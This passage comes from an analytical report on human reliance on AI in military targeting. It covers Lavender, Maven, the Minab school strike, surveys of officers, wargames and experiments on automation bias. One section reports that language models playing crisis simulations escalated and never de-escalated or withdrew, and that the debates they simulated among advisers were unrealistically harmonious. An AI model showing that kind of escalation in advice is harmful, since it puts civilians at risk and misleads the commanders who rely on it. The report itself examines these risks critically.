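The Israeli military rejects this account. It calls Lavender a database for cross-checking sources, and told The Washington Post that its AI tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a "human-led process" more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. An officer who signs off after 20 seconds also meets that requirement, so the two accounts differ less about the procedure than about how much scrutiny it involved.

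The Post's own sources said that checks on targets varied widely. Vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the military cut that to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. These accounts broadly support the earlier ones, but some of the same people may have spoken to both sets of journalists, which would weaken the confirmation.

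### Whether haste came from trust or from orders

An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may trust the system because they believe it is nearly always right. The officer may instead doubt the system but rely on it anyway, because commanders want targets quickly and have decided how many mistakes they will accept.

Much of the evidence points to orders. Somebody with authority cut the number of sources required for confirmation from two to one. Commanders also accepted more civilian deaths. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit in the Gaza war at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The military says its assessments of expected harm follow the law.

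The length of the list did not by itself require rushed vetting. The targeting centre's roughly 300 soldiers, working twelve-hour days on nothing else, could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people in a little over ten days. A third of them could have done it in a month. Spending twenty seconds on each person makes sense only if commanders wanted strikes sooner than that.

The Israeli military said it had used data science to hit 450 targets in the 11-day war of 2021, or about 41 a day. In the war that followed the Hamas attack, it said Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023, or over 400 a day. Israel already had much of the technology in 2021, so the higher pace seems to owe a lot to what commanders wanted after the attack. But the software probably improved between the wars, and officers may have come to trust it more.

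Some evidence also suggests excessive trust. Two people told the Post that former commanders had met to discuss their concerns about a "religious attitude toward AI" in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division that built the tools. An internal audit found that one language program was less accurate than a human officer. Some soldiers worried that the military was relying on face matches without checking whether the people identified were still active in Hamas.

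The software and the casualty limits also reinforced each other. If an army's analysts found only 50 targets a year, they would hardly spend their time on low-level fighters, so a rule allowing 15 civilian deaths for each one would rarely matter. Lavender supplied thousands of low-level targets. Even if every officer had distrusted its scores, the program would have made the rule far more deadly. An Israeli experiment with a replica system can at least control what each participant sees, unlike accounts from the war.

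### What reaches the commander

Some commanders lacked information that might have led them to disagree with the software. An Israeli analyst could click on a prediction to see the intelligence behind it, but senior commanders received reports that did not show whether a person or an algorithm had produced a finding. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told The Washington Post, adding that perhaps even the person writing the report did not know the difference. A commander who knew that the software misread Arabic slang could not tell which findings to doubt for that reason. According to Airwars, the American agency that runs Maven's image recognition does put a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products.

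Software can also determine which options a commander sees. One Israeli unit had to estimate how many civilians remained around some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its program counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast, used that count to estimate how many people were in the district, and divided the estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, a light turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

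Suppose that 10,000 people normally live in the district and phone data indicate that 2,400 remain. The rate is 24%, so the light is green. If the count missed 600 people, such as children without phones and adults with flat batteries, the real rate is 30% and the light should not have been green. A district average also cannot show that one building is full and the next one empty. A commander who sees only the green light has no reason to question the count or the average.

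The soldier who described the program to the Post understood its formula and was stunned by how crude it was. The program was hardly a black box to him, but his understanding made no difference to a commander who never heard his objection.

A ranked list works in a similar way. Suppose that a system assesses 200 buildings and sends the top 40 to a commander. An officer who studied all 200 would disagree with the system about 30 of them: 10 on the list that look civilian and 20 off the list that look military. The commander sees only the 40, so at most 10 of those 30 conflicts can arise. The approvals don't record the other 20, so an auditor who reads them will find that the commander and the system closely agree. Someone choosing among the 40 may also never ask whether striking a building that the system left out would have achieved the same purpose with fewer civilians nearby.

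The American Project Maven began as software for recognising objects in drone video and now sorts potential targets on a large scale. Airwars reports that a vice admiral, then head of the agency responsible for it, said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". That is one every 3.6 seconds. People can review the chosen targets afterwards, but are much less likely to review the dismissed ones.

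Maven can also show a commander something that nobody had noticed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, it detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws partly on an NPR interview with a survivor, Barakat, who said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. Because the observers had missed the vehicle, they had formed no judgement about it that Maven's detection could contradict.

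### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late October.

The fullest public account of that investigation is a September Bloomberg report based on accounts from people involved in it. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of its armed forces. According to EconoTimes' summary of the report, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, then included the site among its recommendations for the first day. Bloomberg's sources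 thought that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds details from Bloomberg that point to causes besides AI. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff drew up and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian harm specialist reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

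The UN mission examined the strike without access to the Pentagon's review. It concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and that the damage did not come from a stray shot at the nearby Guard compound, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission found that the United States had acted with "recklessness" by failing to verify the target, as quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). It did not find that anyone knew the building was a school, so headlines about an "intentional" attack on a school can mislead. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

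In a rival account, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. Military experts said it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. It is also unclear which of Maven's functions the planners used. Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's language model, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the functions Claude powers.

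The two accounts are largely compatible. People left a wrong entry in a database, and Maven passed it on. The accounts differ over whether a slower process without Maven would have caught the mistake. Staff had checked the site several times in earlier years without correcting the entry, so slower reviews had already failed. But those checks did not come right before a planned strike, when planners have the most reason to order new pictures. Most of the claims about Maven come from unnamed officials, who may prefer to blame software, and from its maker, which has an interest in defending it.

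### Whether a doubt could have reached the commander

Satellite pictures show that a wall had separated the school from the Guard compound by 2016, and a commercial picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019, long before the war, an intelligence analyst recorded that the site now looked like a school. The analyst put the note in a digital system that was not connected to the official target database, and it never reached commanders, according to ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a report by the journalist Katrina Manson. At least two databases in which analysts recorded such observations had never been connected to the official one, which dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in changes.

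None of these accounts describes anyone questioning the target on the day. A commander would have found that Maven's recommendation matched the database entry, but the recommendation was apparently based on that entry. This is the same shared-data problem as in the earlier example of the school listed as a barracks. The analyst disagreed with the database seven years before the strike, but the disagreement was not passed on.

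The images might also have been a reason for doubt. ИноСМИ, citing the New York Times, reports that targeting staff used images that nobody had updated for seven years. Images from about 2019 would be newer than the one that shows the football pitch, so anyone who looked closely may have been able to see a school. If so, Semafor's account is too generous to the reviewers.

Civilian-protection staff could also have raised the alarm if the Pentagon had kept them. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon's earlier plan for protecting civilians called for mapping where they were before an attack, and that the administration ended the programme in 2025. A team of ten might still have missed one site among a thousand, but Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website, so a basic search could have found it.

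Former Israeli commanders told the Post of a similar loss. Junior analysts in Unit 8200 had once been able to take a warning straight to senior commanders, but they said the emphasis on technology had weakened that practice. Before the Hamas attack in October 2023, an experienced analyst who had found the group's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. An officer who disputes a machine's recommendation would need the same kind of access, although the analyst was not disputing one.

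### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. Maven now rechecks the intelligence behind a proposed target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg. Planners also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating old targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself.

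The added public information is probably the most useful change. An AI that rereads the same wrong entry can detect that it is old, but only a different source can show that children go to the site every morning. A more capable checker also brings a risk, already exposed by Minab, that staff will take the absence of a warning to mean that a target is safe to strike, which is a less visible form of automation bias. Some staff assumed that Maven would warn them about bad intelligence when it had no such function, and now that it has one, they have more reason to rely on it.

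Central Command could test this by planting entries it knows are out of date among the practice targets. It could then count how many of them Maven flags, to measure how well the software detects outdated entries, and how many of the rest the staff catch, to see whether the flags have made people less careful.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's image recognition arrived at an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi, writing for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, compared alleged American strikes in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

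| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had remained as deadly on average as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 were due to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The share of strikes with reported harm also rose, from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but with numbers this small, that difference could easily arise by chance.

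The counts are uncertain. Airwars collects local reports and grades them. One entry, from Airwars (2018), records children wounded near the town of El Adde, labels the strike a claim from a single source and grades the harm as contested. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that it can be hard to tell who was responsible for a strike, because several forces carry them out in Somalia. The American military's count in 2020 was two deaths. Airwars' minimum at that time was 71 for the whole period since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The new analysis has at least 104 in only four of those years, so Airwars must have added cases since then or included some it previously left out.

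The rules for strikes also changed around the same time. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed in strikes there. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased strikes and deaths without any AI.

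Shabibi acknowledges such factors and concludes that there is no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did, but the figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. The table could look the same if looser rules had made strikes much deadlier and Maven had prevented some of the deaths. A better analysis would compare strikes that used Maven with others from the same months under the same rules, but which strikes used it remains classified. Even that comparison would not show whether officers accepted Maven's detections too readily, because it would leave out every detection they rejected.

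### What a record of overrides would add

The American military may not know which strikes used AI. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven helped identify targets for that night's strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, then said the military had "no way of knowing". Airwars has read hundreds of American reviews of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology.

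As with the famous past cases, some mistakes are far more visible than others. An officer who follows a wrong recommendation can leave bodies and witnesses, but when an analyst wrongly discards a correct one, nobody outside the room may find out. Reports from Gaza and Iran would therefore mostly describe people deferring to machines even if the same people rejected good advice just as often. The reports show that people deferred to machines and how serious the results could be, but not whether this was the more common mistake.

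A log could fill part of this gap if it recorded the officer's judgement before the recommendation appeared, the final decision, and the options that the software or staff had already removed. It could also record what the officer looked at. The Israeli software let analysts click through to the intelligence behind a prediction, so it could presumably have recorded how often they did so and for how long. The US Senate committee's draft rules on record-keeping would cover what the machine did in a dispute, but not necessarily what the officer did.

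An army would still have to find out whether the officer or the system was right, which is especially hard when the officer has refused a strike. It could investigate a random sample of refused targets, using later intelligence or ground troops. Without such a sample, a log would show how often officers overruled the system, but not how often they were right to do so.

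## What officers and officials say and do in surveys and wargames

Accounts from war rarely mention good advice that officers refused. Surveys and wargames can cover such cases because researchers choose what participants see. In surveys, American officers say they trust AI more when it is precise, leaves people some control and operates under outside rules. But in one wargame, the accuracy of an AI weapon made no measurable difference to what experts recommended. In another, a player defended a machine's plan after the team had realised it would not work.

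### What makes officers say they trust a system

Officers asked whether accuracy, oversight and low civilian casualties matter will probably say yes to all three. A conjoint survey instead asks them to rate imaginary systems whose features vary at random. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used this method in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military draws its generals and admirals.

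The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation in force and which other country had adopted the technology. Each officer rated their trust in nine such systems from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute.

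A computer assigned the features independently, so the most precise systems were on average no less lethal and no better regulated than the others. Any difference in their average rating must come from precision or chance. Systems with maximum precision averaged 0.70 and those with moderate precision 0.59, so the effect of precision was 0.11, or just under half a point on the original five-point scale. Lushenko estimated the other effects the same way.

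| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Systems with the highest death toll averaged 0.47, just below the neutral midpoint, while fully autonomous systems still averaged 0.59. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control with a person, so more human control did not always increase trust. Lushenko emphasises international oversight, but American regulation received almost the same average rating (0.66 against 0.67), so the existence of rules seems to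 matter more than who writes them. The platform and other countries' use of the technology had no clear effect.

Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers attach sensible conditions to their trust, but the survey gave officers no recommendation to accept or refuse, so they had no chance to defer. It also included the number of civilians the system had killed, which an officer deciding on a strike cannot know in advance. Although the article is about strategic decisions, the scenario describes a technology that the Army uses in battle. Lushenko thinks the attitudes carry over, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

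### Cadets, British officers and Washington officials

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examines what shapes such cadets' trust. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The difference could come from age or experience, since the senior officers had decades more of both.

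There is less evidence from Britain than Lushenko suggests. Lushenko cites Miron, Sattler and colleagues' *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (2025) as showing that senior British officers weigh similar factors when they judge AI, but the study is about human augmentation, which means using science or technology to raise a person's physical or mental abilities above normal. In it, 43 serving personnel rated nine ethical principles, such as informed consent and privacy, and their ratings are little evidence of whether they would follow a targeting recommendation. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) does deal with AI in British command, and identifies technological limits and legal accountability among the main problems. It draws on interviews and existing literature, which cannot show how much each problem affects trust.

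Officials in Washington seem to worry most about speed. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% put AI accelerating decisions beyond human command among their top three military risks. Almost all (96%) wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56% chose lethal autonomy without human authorisation as a red line. Most (61%) also named intelligence analysis and threat assessment as a major opportunity.

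In written comments, some respondents complained of too much faith in AI and others of too much caution. One described "almost total reliance on LLMs, which are highly unreliable". Another thought that leaders were holding back innovation by focusing too much on risk. A third said that the national security community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others.

The think tank sent 350 invitations, mostly through professional networks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The figures are a reasonable guide to the views of people close to American AI policy, but a poor guide to those of ordinary staff officers.

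None of these surveys measures reliance on AI, which can differ sharply from stated trust. Their questions are about AI in general, not about a recommendation that the respondent thinks is wrong. In a more useful survey, an officer would look at a picture of a building and record a judgement before seeing the system's label. Researchers could vary the system's accuracy and sources at random, as in a conjoint survey, and ask whether the officer would now approve a strike. Behavioural experiments, such as one with 236 West Point cadets that Samotin (2026) describes, come closer to this design.

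### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Wargames at least require people to choose a course of action. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams, totalling 214 national security experts, advise the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, small Chinese vessels surround an American aircraft carrier group, and each team recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the team must plan a response. The two moves include 21 possible actions, and the designers made sure none was clearly best.

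The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate. They also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended, but China's behaviour in the second move did. This is surprising because precision was one of the strongest influences on trust in Lushenko's survey. The experts may have paid more attention to the risk of war than to the weapon's specifications. But with only about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, an effect that raised the share choosing an action from 50% to 70% could easily have gone unnoticed.

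The researchers then had three of OpenAI's language models play the same game. Each model simulated whole teams of six, including their discussions, using backgrounds like those of the human players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. The more advanced GPT-4 did so for only 10 actions, and GPT-4o for only 9.

The models did not consistently recommend more force than the experts did. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically, but no more likely to let it fire by itself. The second move showed no clear pattern. The models also differed from each other, with GPT-3.5 more likely than the other two to recommend firing at the Chinese vessels.

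Small changes to the briefing altered the models' choices. Lamparth and colleagues tested a briefing that left out the president's instructions to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. When they added those instructions, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often, and the other two models chose to hold fire less often. But describing all the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated discussions were also far too harmonious, so a commander who asked such a model to simulate a debate among advisers might get very little disagreement.

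Even a perfect match on these frequencies would not show how often a commander would disagree with a model's advice. Suppose half of the human teams hold fire, and a model recommends it in half of its games. The averages are identical, but if the choices are otherwise unrelated, a team given the model's advice would disagree with it half the time. The models were also used to imitate human teams, while a military planning tool would normally be designed to give the best advice possible. The experts never saw the models' choices, so the game could not show whether anyone would have followed them.

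Language models have shown a stronger tendency to escalate in other simulations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation of a 14-day crisis in which language models controlled eight countries. Every model escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. These simulations had no human players, so they cannot show how far the models' choices differed from what experts would have done. Payne warns that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

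### When players received the machine's advice

In two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, officers saw the machine's proposals. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game about the Pacific in which one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound, but about half an hour into the game the players realised that it did not account for limits on resources. One of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

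This is close to a textbook case of automation bias, because the player followed the machine after evidence against it had appeared. But it is a single remark by one member of one team, and the rest of the team apparently recognised the problem. No team received a sound plan for comparison, so nobody can tell whether these players would have accepted anything Donovan proposed.

In the other exercise, Army strategists in training had to propose a policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first suggestion, so here the players did depart from the machine's advice. But both the students and Donovan overlooked Taiwan, which the facilitator thought they should have considered, so the students had no advice on that point to disagree with. Wilcox and Metcalf, who describe their evidence as anecdotal, blame a basic inability of generative AI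 to reason about new situations. One session with one model cannot establish that, especially when neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan.

### The Air Force's battle-management exercises

The US Air Force's DASH exercises test software that helps staff decide which aircraft, ships or other forces to use against a problem. In one 2025 round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The tools were about as accurate as human staff. For one tool, 70% of recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

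That works out at about 300 solutions per problem. Even at ten seconds each, a person would need nearly 17 hours to check all 6,000, so in practice the software would have to filter out most of them first. Respondents to the think tank's survey were worried about this kind of pace.

The next round, in September 2025, compared tools from six companies and one Air Force team with American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems included planning an airstrike and protecting a drifting warship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the plans made with the best tools, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human ones.

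If those figures held in a real headquarters, officers who rejected the software's plan for their own would usually be making a mistake. There are several reasons to doubt that they would hold:

- The 97% belongs to the best performer, which the Air Force could identify only afterwards. An army has to choose a tool before the battle.
- The company behind it had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the briefing documents so that its software could process them, the exercise's director told Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).
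- The organisers deliberately put the human staff under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. The director said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

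Some of these conditions would also exist in war. Staff will be tired, the problem may be new to them, and people forget details from briefings. A fairer test would also use experienced staff on familiar problems, to find out where the software's advantage shrinks or disappears. Breaking Defense notes that planning algorithms made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts an enthusiastic Air Force press release with a more measured assessment at a conference days later.

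The Air Force calls these exercises "human-machine teaming", but its headline figures compare people with machines and do not show how many of the software's bad plans the operators caught or how many good ones they rejected. Henley reports that operators began sceptical and trusted the tools more as they used them. One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. These accounts suggest well-calibrated trust, but trust could also have risen because the operators stopped checking the outputs.

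Suppose operators can tell a viable plan from a flawed one 90% of the time, and the software gives them 100 plans, of which 97 are viable. They would catch nearly all of the 3 flawed plans but also reject about 10 good ones. When the software has hundreds of alternatives ready, rejecting those 10 does little harm, and checking is probably worthwhile. Excessive distrust is therefore less harmful in this kind of planning than in air defence, as long as there is time to look at another plan.

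### What a game without real stakes can show

Examining the plans that players refuse helps only if someone can judge which plans were good. The Air Force had its plans assessed for viability. The Taiwan game had no right answer, so a model that differed from the experts was not necessarily wrong, and the experts' choices show only what such people tend to do.

Players also know that nobody will die, and it is hard to say how this affects their choices. An officer who fears killing civilians might reject a doubtful target in war but accept it in a game. One who fears blame might reject it in a game but follow the machine in war, because overruling it would be harder to defend at an inquiry. Time pressure is easier to reproduce, as the Air Force showed in Las Vegas, but an hour of stress is a weak substitute for weeks of poor sleep. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey also left out such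 strains.

These problems matter less for some questions than for others. Fear probably affects whether a tired commander will overrule the software, but it does not affect whether the software can produce a workable refuelling plan in a minute. Comparisons between groups in the same game are also more reliable than raw percentages, because all the players face the same artificial conditions. The War College could run its Pacific game with many teams, give half of them a sound plan and half a plan with a known flaw, and count how many teams in each group keep their plan.

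## Experiments on how soldiers use AI advice

In an experiment, researchers can give people right or wrong advice and record who follows it. Five recent experiments did roughly this with military tasks, three of them with cadets or serving personnel, and the results seem to clash. In one, civilians reversed most of their decisions when a robot disagreed with them, although its answers were random. In another, an AI's labels had little effect on whether Australian trainee officers decided to shoot. In a third, Israeli personnel were warier of targets from an AI than of targets from human analysts.

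### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds of only 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or wholly hidden.

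After most answers, participants received a suggestion and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion, but that figure includes rounds where the suggestion agreed with them. The suggestions were right about half the time, so they would have contradicted participants in about half the rounds, however skilled the participants were. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the suggestion matched, people changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

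Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners tend to overestimate what they understand. They scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20% for the lowest scores to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for the highest. The pattern fits the theory but is modest. Few people scored at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

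Skill at the task made a similar difference. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. The perfect scorers also responded more to how the AI was described, switching about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing.

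None of these figures measures how often people relied on AI too much, because a switch can correct a mistake as well as cause one. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking the AI's answer and may gain if the AI is any good. Among participants with low practice scores, around 50% of switches by those who knew least about AI replaced a wrong answer with a right one, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most. So within this group, the people who knew most about AI were better at choosing when to switch.

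### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

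The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, in 3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they seem to include trials in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

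The cadets also changed their answer more often when told the source was well tested (8.5% of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. The ratio between the cadets' two rates is more reliable than the rates, because a summary table in the paper gives their overall switching rate as 14%, about twice the rate in the text.

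Calibrated trust includes paying attention to how well a system has been tested, but that could not help anyone in this experiment because the researchers chose right and wrong suggestions at random. The "extensively tested" source was wrong as often as the other one. If an army's software came with an exaggerated account of its testing, its officers would be in the same position, and those who listened most carefully to the briefing would be misled the most.

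Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had taken part three years earlier. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. They may also have tried harder, since they had volunteered and received a small bonus in their course marks. In the adjusted analysis, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

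The cadets' opinions may be a better clue. They found AI more exciting than the public did, but were much less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people. Cadets disagreed with that claim by a margin of 7 percentage points, while the public agreed with it by a margin of 27 points.

### What the 44% figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. The paper's totals suggest that most of these trials were not cases of people rejecting good advice. If they all were, cadets would have rejected good advice about eleven times as often as they accepted bad advice.

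The paper counts a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch, but a cadet who had already given the right answer had no reason to switch. The paper says the analysis was limited to cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the number of trials suggests otherwise. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, for a total of 1,180 trials, and about 44% of these, or 519, came with AI advice. The analysis has 516 trials, so it appears to include nearly all the trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet.

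The advice would have been correct in about half of the 516 trials, or 258, and the paper counts 229 cases of aversion. If all 229 were real refusals of correct advice, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of those 258 trials. That is hard to believe of people who got 77% of the practice rounds right.

If the cadets' first answers in the easier rounds were also right 77% of the time, the right advice would have matched their answers in about 199 of the 258 trials, leaving about 59 conflicts. Cadets would have refused the right advice in about 30 of these and accepted it in about 29. Wrong advice would have produced about 199 conflicts, and the cadets accepted it in 20 of them. Their relative AI-reliance would therefore be about 49% and their relative self-reliance about 90%.

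This is an inference from published totals, and it depends heavily on the share of first answers assumed to be right. Cadets refused correct advice in about 63% of conflicts if 70% of their first answers were right, but in only about 25% if 85% were. The study therefore doesn't establish how averse the cadets were, although they probably turned down a fair amount of good advice.

The apparent tie between cadets and the public is also doubtful. If between 52% and 65% of the public's first answers were right, the same calculation implies that the public refused right advice in 70% to 80% of conflicts. Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would show less aversion than the public and concluded from the similar percentages that they did not, but the prediction may have been correct. The researchers also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's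 first answer. Recounting the original data without the cases where the AI agreed with the first answer would settle most of these doubts.

### A robot that disagrees at random

People deferred to the AI far more often in the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants were American students and adults recruited online, not soldiers. They first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. They then acted as drone operators deciding whether to fire missiles.

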